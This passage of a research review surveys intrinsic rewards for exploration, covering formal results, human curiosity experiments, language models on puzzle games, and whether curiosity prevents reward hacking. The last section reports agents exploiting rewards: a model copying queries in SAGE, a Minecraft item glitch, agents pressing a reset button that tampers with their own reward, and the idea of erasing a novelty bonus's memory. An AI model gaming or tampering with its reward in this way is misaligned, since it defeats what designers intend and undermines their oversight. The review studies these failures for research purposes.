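The remedies above mostly concern whether the agent ends up doing the task. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) examine the more basic question of whether maximising an intrinsic reward leads to good exploration at all, even with perfect training. They answer it using the example of a machine with an alarm and a display.

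The alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. In play mode, the machine does not reveal this, but the display stays on and shows a digit that the agent controls and a colour chosen at random. The agent already knows the probabilities that govern the display, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

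Inspection is clearly more informative, because an agent that inspects can reproduce anything the display would have shown by tossing a coin for the colours, while an agent that plays can't reproduce the answer it missed. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later. Viteri and colleagues generalise this comparison by defining one policy as exploring at least as well as another if its record, together with random numbers, is enough to produce records like the other's in every possible version of the environment. The first policy explores strictly better if the reverse is not possible.

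They then worked out which policies maximise each intrinsic reward.

The machine has four possible observations. A count bonus gives the agent 1 the first time it sees each one, 1/√2 the second time, and so on. An agent that inspects sees almost only zeros, because the display is off and the alarm is nearly always silent, so its total bonus over 64 observations is at most about 16. An agent that plays can spread its observations over more values and get about 23. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

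A reward for surprise has the same result. The agent earns one bit for each new colour forever, even though it fully knows how the machine chooses colours. With any discount factor below 1, the best policies never inspect. Empowerment fails because the agent controls the digit when the display is on and nothing when it is off. In a separate example, the best policies under DIAYN's reward for distinct skills took the one informative action at most half the time.

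These are the best possible policies for each reward, so better training would not help.

### Which information rewards work

Rewarding changes in belief is more promising, but the details matter. Viteri and colleagues compared two actions in a world with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four bits at once, while the other reveals only three, one after another.

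They considered four ways to measure a change from old probabilities q to new probabilities p over the 16 possible worlds. Information gain is Σ p log₂(p/q), the Brier reward is Σ(p − q)², the Hellinger reward is Σ(√p − √q)², and the absolute reward is Σ|p − q|. The total undiscounted rewards are as follows.

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
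| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Under the absolute reward, learning one bit always counts as a change of 1, because it rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. Three such steps earn 3, but learning everything at once earns only 1.88, because the total change in one step can never exceed 2. An agent with this reward therefore earns more by learning slowly and missing a bit. The Hellinger reward has the same fault, and agents with either reward still prefer the worse action at any discount factor from 0.9 upwards.

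Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because, on average, their totals depend only on what the agent believes at the start and at the end, so the agent gets no extra reward for learning the same thing in more steps. This resembles potential-based shaping, where the intermediate terms also cancel.

Viteri and colleagues proved that if one policy explores strictly better than another, it also earns strictly more total information gain, without discounting. The same holds for the Brier reward and for any other reward whose expected total is the change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. If any policies explore at least as well as every other policy, such policies are exactly the ones that maximise these rewards. These results assume a finite number of possible worlds, each of which the agent initially considers possible.

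The alarm example shows why the number of worlds matters, because the alarm could ring at any of infinitely many times. Suppose the agent begins with a 50% belief that it will never ring, and each later time is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the probability that it will still ring is about 0.1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. An agent that skips the inspection therefore becomes almost certain anyway. Over unlimited time, it gains the same two bits on average as an agent that inspects, so the undiscounted total favours neither. With any discount factor below 1, information gain favours inspection because the answer comes sooner.

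Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many possible worlds. It directly measures how badly one policy's record reproduces the records of others. No general algorithm can calculate this score, so they tested simpler versions on 22 small sets of four or eight worlds. They chose three-step policies and tested whether their records could reproduce four-step ones. A version that minimised the average error did better than the Brier reward on 18 sets, tied on two and did worse on two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward, and they do not claim a general advantage.

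The proofs also assume that the agent can list the possible worlds and update its beliefs about them exactly. An agent that learns from images can only approximate this, for example with an ensemble, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues showed that an ensemble can also fail when the television is noisy enough.

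## How people explore, and how agents compare

Research on intrinsic rewards was largely inspired by human curiosity, and psychologists have since used these rewards to model how people explore. They put people in environments like the ones researchers use to test agents, record every choice, and work out which intrinsic reward would best reproduce those choices. If people follow a reward that keeps them away from noise, that reward might be worth giving to agents.

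### Searching without feedback

In *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues had 12 people search for a hidden picture. The screen showed one picture at a time with four grey disks below it, and clicking on a disk brought up the next picture. Seven of the pictures formed a path to the goal, and three others were traps. At each picture on the path, one disk moved the player a step closer to the goal, two led to a trap and one did nothing. In a trap, only one of the four disks led back to the start of the path. The players knew what the goal looked like, but they got no sign of whether they were getting closer.

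A player who clicks at random picks the right disk before a wrong one a third of the time at each state, and so gets through all seven states once in 2,187 attempts. Including the time lost in traps, this takes roughly 10,000 clicks. The participants needed 118 on average, with a range of 34 to 214. Before they had seen the goal, they also got better at leaving the traps and choosing the right disks, so they can't have been learning from reward alone.

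Xu and colleagues found that a model that seeks novelty explained these choices better than models that seek surprise or uncertainty. They defined the novelty of a state as

−log [(C + 1) / (t + 11)]

where C is the number of visits to the state, t is the number of steps so far, and 11 is the number of states. Suppose a player has made 100 clicks and seen one trap 40 times. The novelty of the trap is about 1.0, while a state the player has never reached has a novelty of about 4.7. Because players keep falling into the traps, the rarest states are the ones nearest the goal, and seeking novelty leads in the right direction.

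Surprise, by contrast, seemed to affect how quickly the players learned. After five rounds, the researchers secretly swapped two of the pictures on the path. The players then took 68 clicks on average to find the goal again, and the model that best fitted their behavior learned faster after each unexpected picture.

### A region of random pictures

Nothing in that environment was random, so other kinds of curiosity would also have led players to the goal. To distinguish between them, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues added the equivalent of a noisy TV (*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, 2025). Their environment had 61 states, with three disks at each state except the goals. Six states formed the path, two were traps and three were goals. The other 50 were pictures in a separate, unrewarded region that the player could enter from the fourth state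 on the path. There, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two brought up another of the 50 pictures at random.

The researchers recruited 63 people, who had to reach a goal five times. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They did not know that the path almost always led to the same goal, with a chance of about one in 100 million of ending at either of the others. That goal was worth 2 francs for some participants, and 3 or 4 for others.

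People who had found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep looking. They searched for longer than the others and spent more of their time among the random pictures, and their searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds. But some people who had found the 4-franc goal also kept returning to the random pictures, although they had nothing to gain.

The participants drew a map of the environment from memory after the experiment, and their maps showed that they were not simply lost. At least 75% of them drew each link on the way to the last state before the goal, and 30 of the 57 people in the final analysis drew that whole route correctly.

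Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four versions of one learning algorithm to the choices. One sought novelty, one surprise and one information gain, while the fourth had no intrinsic reward. The novelty-seeking version best described most participants, followed by the information-gain version. The novelty-seeking version correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

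These researchers' measure of novelty helps explain why the attraction lasted. Suppose a player spends half the time among the 50 random pictures. Each picture makes up about 1% of what the player sees, which gives it a novelty of about 4.6. A picture on the path that makes up 10% has a novelty of 2.3. These values stay the same however long the player continues, whereas a count bonus or information gain would fade.

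The evidence for novelty has limits. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say it summarises behaviour and may not reflect how people decide. The versions driven by surprise or information gain also reproduced several of the same patterns. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of clicks. Three of the four had already found the 4-franc goal, so the exclusions may have removed some of the clearest cases of pointless exploration.

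Participants also had to act to get each new picture, unlike someone watching static on a television. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling through videos on social media. People may well scroll for an hour even if they would lose interest in static.

### Do people follow learning progress?

People who use learning progress to decide what to explore should avoid getting stuck on noise, because they can't get better at predicting something random. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people explore this way. Their 382 online participants met four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In one family, the answer depended on the only feature that varied. In another, two features varied but only one mattered. In a third, harder family, the answer depended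 on a combination of two features. In the last, the preferred food was random.

After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, each person made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families, because there would be a test. The other 186 could choose as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its guesses.

| Monster family | Expecting a test | Free to choose |
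|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature and one distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

People who expected a test spent about 92 of their 250 guesses on the family they could never learn, but they still learned more overall. In this group, 88 of 196 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of 186 in the other group. The instructions said only that a monster's appearance might predict its food, so it was reasonable to keep trying for a while, as a student would with a weak topic before an exam.

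Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w₁ · PC + w₂ · LP

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts, LP is the change in that share between the earlier and later attempts, and the weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. For more than 70% of people in each group, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms. Learning progress therefore did influence people, whether or not they expected a test.

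Following learning progress also helped people learn. Among those whose choices depended mainly on it, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to families where they made many mistakes. The second group did worse partly because they spent more time on the random family.

However, luck can look like progress. If someone makes seven guesses about the random monsters and then eight more, the share of correct answers will typically rise or fall by about 26 percentage points between the two sets. A person who judges progress over so few attempts may easily feel close to a breakthrough.

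In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) found a similar mixture of motives when there was no reward. In their study, 55 adults played hide-and-seek with three characters who hid behind a hedge, and could switch characters at any time. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a spot that rarely moved. Another hid close to a spot that moved often, and the third was in between.

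The adults became more likely to leave a character as their learning progress fell. When they chose the next one, they favoured characters they had played with less and those they could expect to learn more from. Novelty had the larger effect, but its effect weakened over the session. Players did not get better at predicting the character with scattered hiding places, and they liked that character least.

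The same team gave the game to four-year-olds in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024). The 87 children in the final analysis also chose characters by novelty and expected learning progress, and the size of their prediction errors had no clear effect on their choices. On average, the children did not get better at the game. Those who improved were more likely to stay with a character while they were learning from it, whereas those who did not improve tended to stay with familiar characters.

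Adults disliked the noisy character, but the 50 random pictures appealed to players. One difference is that the noisy character looked the same on every turn, while the random region kept producing pictures that players had rarely seen. People may be drawn to the variety that randomness produces more than to randomness itself. If so, they would be much like an agent with a novelty bonus, though learning progress would give them some added protection against getting stuck.

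### Knowledge, goals and boredom

Much of people's advantage over agents in exploring comes from what they already know. A better curiosity signal is unlikely to be the main reason, since noise can distract people too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a video game to hide the visual cues that people normally rely on. Some of these changes raised the time people took to solve it from 2 minutes to more than 20. The most important knowledge was very general, such as the expectation that objects matter.

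In Montezuma's Revenge, a person recognises a ladder, a key and a skull, and can plan before moving. A pure RL agent has to discover what each of them does. Prior knowledge explains only part of people's advantage, though. Xu and colleagues assigned pictures and disks to the states at random, so knowing about keys and ladders would not have helped their players. The players still needed only about 1% of the clicks that random play would take.

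People also set goals for themselves. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) recorded what players said to themselves during Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They could analyse the remarks of ten children. Children who stated goals, such as "I need meat!", in a larger share of their remarks tended to reach more milestones per game, with a correlation of 0.8. There was no such relationship for questions children asked aloud, or for goals stated by adults.

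Ten children are too few to settle the matter, and most of them had played Minecraft before. A child who already knows that wood makes a table can both name that goal and achieve it. Still, a goal could plausibly motivate a player when a novelty bonus cannot. A player who needs more wood for a table has a reason to cut down a fifth tree, even though it offers nothing new.

Boredom is another possible safeguard. The adults Poli and colleagues studied behaved as bored players would, though the study did not measure boredom. They tended to leave when they stopped learning, and became more likely to leave the longer they had stayed. An agent rewarded for surprise has no such reason to leave a noisy TV.

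However, boredom did not keep Modirshanechi and colleagues' participants away from the random pictures, perhaps because the experiment was too short. Boredom can also end useful exploration. Some of the children who played Crafter stopped early while making rapid progress.

### Children in mazes

Few experiments have put people and agents in the same environment. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) proposed doing this with DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes for training agents. They built a controller that gave young children the same four movements as an agent. The children first explored a maze with no goal, then looked for a sweet in a maze with the same layout.

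| Children's free exploration | Share of maze explored | Average steps to the sweet |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 95 |
| Medium | 44% | 89 |
| High | up to 71% | 66 |

Children who had explored more without a goal found the sweet sooner, presumably because they knew the maze better. They may also have been better with the controller, which would have helped them both explore and find the sweet. When the researchers blocked the most direct route, earlier exploration no longer predicted how quickly a child found the sweet.

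The children searched quite systematically. The depth-first search algorithm follows a path to a dead end, then returns to the last junction with an untried branch. At junctions and dead ends, the children's moves matched this algorithm about 90% of the time when they explored freely and 96% when they were looking for the sweet. An agent following this rule would not move back and forth at junctions as an epsilon-greedy agent does.

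In a second experiment, some of the children had apples placed along the way to the goal. Early data suggested that these children explored less, as one would expect of an agent with a dense reward. Surprisingly, they did no worse later when their usual route was blocked.

Kosoy and colleagues were still collecting data and had not yet run any reinforcement learning agents in the mazes. They argued that most such agents have to reach an interesting place by chance before a bonus can bring them back to it, while children seek out places they have not seen. This was true of many methods at the time, but an agent that plans with a model of its environment can also look for information in advance. Caron and colleagues later built an agent that did this.

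### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues tested both people and agents in Crafter, a game where players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight monsters in a world that is different each time. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over play for up to 20 minutes. They explained the controls but gave no goal and showed no score.

They compared these players with three kinds of agent, each trained for a million steps. NovelD received a bonus for moving from familiar states into unfamiliar ones, and APT received one for visiting a wide variety of states. The third kind received a reward designed for the game, with 1 point for each milestone the agent reached for the first time in an episode, 0.1 for regaining health, and −0.1 for losing it.

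Adults did better than both kinds of curious agent on all five measures of exploration, which covered milestones and how much of the map they visited. They did better than the children on all but one. The agents with the designed reward did better than the curious agents on most measures and matched the adults on the average number of milestones per game. This match is less impressive than it looks, because their reward was almost the same as the measure.

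The largest difference was that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar scores. People took about five steps a second, or roughly 6,000 in 20 minutes of play. At that speed, a million steps would take about 56 hours. The agents received a labelled description of the objects around them instead of an image, so poor vision can't explain the difference.

But more than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had already played Minecraft, where players also cut down trees to make a pickaxe. The comparison therefore combines the effects of curiosity, prior knowledge and learning speed, and can't show how much each contributes.

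Lidayan and colleagues also asked which intrinsic rewards went with successful play. They measured the entropy of the states each player visited, the player's empowerment, and information gain. Players who reached more milestones had higher entropy and empowerment, but not reliably higher information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest that agents might seek variety early in training and control later.

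This relationship arises partly from how the researchers measured these quantities. The description of each state included everything the player was carrying, so a player who made a new tool entered new states and tended to raise the entropy. The researchers added up empowerment over all the states a player had visited, so reaching more states tended to raise the total too. Their measure of information gain also went up when a player tried many useless actions. We therefore can't tell from the correlations what successful players were seeking.

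Rewarding variety did not reliably produce it either. APT was rewarded for entropy but ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. Its reward measured entropy using a learned description of the game, while the researchers measured it using their own. As in MiniHack, the result may depend largely on what counts as a different state.

### Language models in games without instructions

Language models bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new game, and recent tests show how much this changes their comparison with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of 135 small puzzle games made for such tests. Each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. Players can use a few keys and sometimes click on a square, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made sure random play would solve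 a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

The foundation recorded 486 members of the public trying candidate games, with ten people for each game. It kept a game only if at least two of its ten players completed every level on their first attempt. People can solve 100% of the games in this sense, though many individual attempts failed.

An agent's score for a level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly typical successful person took and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Going faster than the person earns only a little extra. Later levels count for more, so an agent that solved only the easy first level of every five-level game, as fast as people did, would score about 7% overall.

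In March 2026, the four leading models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they failed even most of the easy levels. The winning entry in a preview contest the year before had scored 12.58% on a different set of games. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those actions as it could to find a winning combination by chance.

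By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning setting, where it scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison harder for the model. Once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

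These scores depend heavily on the model's memory. In the standard setup, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The score of 99.9% came from a setup that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With the reasoning setting at "low", the same change raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The agents that had to find an invisible path also did much better with an improved memory network, so memory seems to limit exploration in very different kinds of agent.

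Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the steps it still planned to take. This approach is very different from that of an agent that repeats whatever happened to earn reward. Unlike someone in a maze with a marked exit, Astra had to find out both what each action did and what the goal was.

Astra is not a pure RL agent, so its score is not evidence that reward alone can produce this kind of exploration. The test also doesn't show that a curiosity bonus would produce it.

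The test also counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they include nothing like a noisy TV.

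### Learning over several attempts

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied whether players improve when they replay the same game. The researchers wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar and sometimes perverse rules. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players get five or ten attempts at each game and must work out the rules from the results. The models keep records of earlier attempts, but their parameters do not change.

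The researchers recruited between 21 and 30 college students for each game. In the table, 100 is a reference score, usually the best possible. The highest score comes from a player's best attempt, and the average score is taken over all attempts. Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model run commands and keep files while it plays.

| Player | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
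| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The best person had a higher peak score than the best agent, but this comparison strongly favours people. For each game, the researchers took the highest scorer out of more than 20 people, so the top row combines different people's best results, while the agents' figures are averages over three runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people will be about two standard deviations above the average person. Every agent setup except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode scored higher than the average participant. The best agents also had higher average scores than the best people, because they repeated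 good strategies more consistently.

Li and colleagues think that people reached higher peaks than agents because they varied their strategies more. They scored the similarity of the action sequences in consecutive attempts from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.54 for the top three people in each game and 0.66 for agents. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

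The second difference is weak evidence. People made 13 recoveries out of 39 and agents made 52 out of 238, and a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten even if all the attempts were independent. Choosing people for their high peaks also favours those who set a new best late. The agents compared were six versions of Claude Opus 5 with different kinds of memory, and did not include the Claude Code setup that scored best.

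The records do include clear cases of agents that settled too early. In a game about combining gems, one agent saw a combination fail and wrote itself a rule never to combine gems of that level. It then repeated a plan that scored 426 points, although the best possible score was 791. Another agent tried only one combination of advanced gems, and its instructions for later attempts ruled out all the others. These agents got stuck for much the same reason as the maze agent that never enters the side passage, except that a written rule held them back instead of a low action probability.

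Keeping the full record of earlier attempts can help an agent, because it can go back to the evidence and revise a wrong conclusion. Giving the model Kimi K3 its complete history worked better than four methods that condensed experience into lessons, workflows or instructions. But with Claude Opus 5, two of those methods reached higher peak performance than the complete history did.

People also stopped exploring too soon in some games. In one game, players had to work out the hidden rules of a machine by testing it. The two people with the highest scores ran 57 and 74 tests over their first three attempts, but only one test between them over the last two. In one run of the same game, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to search for rules that fit its test results, then another to check whether other rules would fit equally well. It scored 100 on each of its last two attempts.

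## Does curiosity prevent reward hacking?

An agent that explores well finds more ways to earn reward, including ways its designers never intended. Whether curiosity makes reward hacking more or less likely therefore depends largely on how much reward the unintended ways earn.

### Exploits that pay more or less than the task

In the maze with the marked square, the exit is worth about 0.89 to an agent that takes the 12-step route. If every step onto the square gives a reward of 0.1, hopping on and off it for 100 steps is worth about 3.2. If the designer cuts this reward to 0.01, hopping is worth about 0.32. The table shows where an agent ends up if it learns to repeat the best behaviour it has found.

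| | Square pays 0.1 | Square pays 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from hopping | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Return from the exit | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Agent that has found only the exit | goes to the exit | goes to the exit |
| Agent that has found only the hopping | hops | hops |
| Agent that has found both | hops | goes to the exit |

When the exploit yields more reward than the task, exploration causes the problem by leading the agent to the exploit. An agent that never noticed the square would have kept walking to the exit. In CoastRunners, a more curious agent would probably have found the lagoon sooner. When the exploit yields less reward than the task, an agent that keeps hopping is stuck, and exploration can help it find the larger reward.

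Hopping for 3.2 remains the best policy if the curiosity bonus fades or is policy-invariant, like that of Forbes and colleagues. A lasting bonus can change how the policies rank, but not necessarily in favour of what the designer wanted.

Language models can also settle on an exploit that earns less reward than they could get. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for how well a search engine then ranked the relevant documents. When instructed to keep a query unless it found a better one, the model left about half of the queries unchanged. Copying was safe because the search engine already handled the original wording well and many sensible rewrites scored lower. With instructions that encouraged alternatives, the model changed 95% of the queries and the search score rose from 0.671 to 0.694. Adding a penalty for copying raised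 the share of changed queries to 99.8%, but the score fell slightly to 0.692, perhaps because some queries were best left alone. Wang and colleagues call the copying reward hacking. It was also a case of getting stuck, because the model could have earned more by rewriting more of the queries.

Knowledge of human play, as well as exploration, can help an agent get past a reward hack. *AI Finds A Way* describes a Minecraft agent that OpenAI rewarded for obtaining useful items. The agent found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared without any crafting. This earned the reward, but the item was useless, so the agent could not make the tools that led to larger rewards. Agents that started from a general model of human play got stuck on this trick. Agents that started from a model of the first few minutes of human play did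 not, probably because they already had a strong habit of crafting properly. That starting knowledge got them to the larger rewards, and an agent that reaches those regularly has good reason to abandon the trick.

### Curious agents as game testers

Video game studios want to find exploits before their players do, and curious agents are good at this. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let 320 agents loose on a 3D map at the game company Electronic Arts. The map was 500 metres square and full of jumps, climbable walls and lifts. The agents trained with PPO and had no task. Their only reward for reaching a point was

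r = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of times that any of the agents had been near that point. The reward starts at about 0.5 and falls to zero by the 500th visit.

The best version covered about 90% of the map in a day. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they also started from rarely visited places. The researchers had planted some faults, such as a section of wall that looked solid but wasn't, and the curious agents went through it. They also found unplanned faults. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb onto a platform without using the lift. Elsewhere, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the map.

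These agents had no task reward to hack. But if the designers had rewarded them for reaching the platform, intending them to learn to use the lift, the same curiosity would have led them to the climbable corner instead.

Other work at the company is consistent with this. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) report that deep reinforcement learning increased test coverage and found exploits in several types of game. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation, so agents explore around routes that people have demonstrated.

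An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find one exploit and stop looking for others. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. In 20 separate runs, every agent settled on one of two shots. The researchers then trained agents one after another, and gave each new agent no reward for a goal that used the same type of shot as an earlier agent's goal and came from within 2 metres of its position. In a series of 30 agents, 19 found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. When the researchers first used the method, six of the strategies it produced matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of play. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers' recording code had not allowed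 for.

This suggests that designers could use curious agents to search for exploits, then repair the reward or the environment before training the agent they plan to use. People would still have to decide which strategies count as exploits. They would also have to check the repairs. Two series of runs found partly different strategies, so if an exploit does not reappear after a repair, the second search may have missed it.

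### A reward that agents could reset

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University describes agents that kept using an exploit even though they had also found the task's larger reward. The simple argument implies that this should not happen.

Most of the experiments used DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1, with slightly less for slower solutions. The agents also had an intrinsic reward modelled on needs like hunger. They had three needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects, and opening or closing doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew slowly. The sum of the squared needs is the drive,

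D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the amount by which the drive fell, or lost the amount by which it rose.

In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agents a reset button, an action that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it was a form of reward tampering because it relieved the needs without any progress on the task.

The reward has a built-in limit, which might seem to make it safe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that capping the reward may be an effective defence in some cases, and notes that the cap might have to apply to the total and not to each step. Here the total does have a cap. Without discounting, the intrinsic reward over T steps adds up to

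(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because the terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The final drive D_T cannot be negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75.

With discounting, the drive at step t appears with weight +γᵗ at the start of one step and −γᵗ⁻¹ at the end of the step before. The negative weight is larger, which leaves

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

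Every term after D₀ is zero or negative, so the button does not raise the limit above 0.75. Pressing it at the start gives the agent the whole 0.75 at once. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and a second press only gives back the 0.03 that the agent lost while they grew.

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated that, at this growth rate, pressing the button once and then taking the shortest route to the goal earned at least 1.48 on each of 200 layouts. The best policy presses the button once or twice and then solves the task.

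The agents did not learn this policy. With the button, they solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task, KeyCorridor, in none of 20 runs with the button and in all 20 without it.

This is a failure of learning, because solving the task would have earned the most reward. A perfect learner would have circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, but it would have reached the goal in DoorKey. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they earned about 0.7 in total, less than half of what the best solutions would have earned.

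The agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically within the first 27,000 of 2 million steps. Of those 79 runs, 77 still ended in failure, and only seven of the 77 showed signs of having partly learned the task first. Reaching the goal once was clearly not enough for the agents to learn the task, though reaching it more often might have helped.

The agents did not press the button unusually often either. At the slower of two growth rates, they pressed it on about 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from random choice among seven actions. Their policies had stayed almost random. Metoyer suggests, in an explanation that remains untested, that nearly random behaviour already collects almost the whole 0.75 when the button is available. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then mask the rare reward for the goal, because PPO rescales the advantages within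 each batch.

The next table compares different rewards on DoorKey, with 20 runs each. All the versions with needs use the slower growth rate.

| Reward during training | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no button | 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free button | 1 |
| Same, with a charge of 0.01 per press | 3 |
| Same, with a charge of 0.1 per press | 20 |
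| Same, with a charge of 1 per press | 20 |

The needs helped as long as the agent could relieve them only by acting in the maze. When it could also relieve them by pressing a button without penalty, they were worse than no intrinsic reward. A penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button fixed this completely, although Metoyer had predicted that it would leave most runs unsolved, but learning was still slower than without the button. Penalizing a shortcut also requires the designer to know that it exists.

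Agents learned another exploit even without the button. When the needs grew quickly, many learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. This relieved one need while the other two kept growing, so the agents usually lost reward overall. Starting agents near the goal early in training didn't help, as it should have if they had merely found the goal too late. Ten of 20 still repeated the pick-ups, compared with nine of 20 without this help. In KeyCorridor, agents also picked up the key repeatedly at first, but nearly all of them stopped and solved the task. Agents therefore sometimes abandon exploits that earn less reward, but designers can't rely on this.

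These results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer did not vary the strength of PPO's entropy bonus, which could matter a great deal when policies stay close to random. The needs were also only partly a form of curiosity, and most of their benefit came from the rewards for handling the key and the door. Agents with only the need for new views solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 17 of 20 for agents with an ordinary novelty bonus.

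None of these experiments tested a novelty bonus whose memory the agent could erase. That might be worse, because with a count-based bonus, an agent that could wipe its record of visits would find every square new again and could collect the bonus indefinitely. Tampering might then be the policy that earns the most reward, as well as one the agent could easily learn.

### Rewards found by automated search

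A person designed those needs, and a search over many possible rewards might find a more robust one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with rewards based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or opening a box. Twelve numbers set how much each event mattered, how far it relieved a need, and how fast the need returned. Two search methods tried 120 candidates each, using 1,560 training runs in total.

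The main test used the reward selected by the more sophisticated method. On DoorKey, agents with this reward solved the task in all 20 runs, compared with eight of 20 for the task reward alone. The reward also helped on a harder version of KeyCorridor that was not used in the search. Averaged over training, agents reached the goal in 46% of episodes, compared with less than 1% for the task reward alone and 6% for a novelty bonus. But they learned to solve it reliably in only four of the 20 runs.

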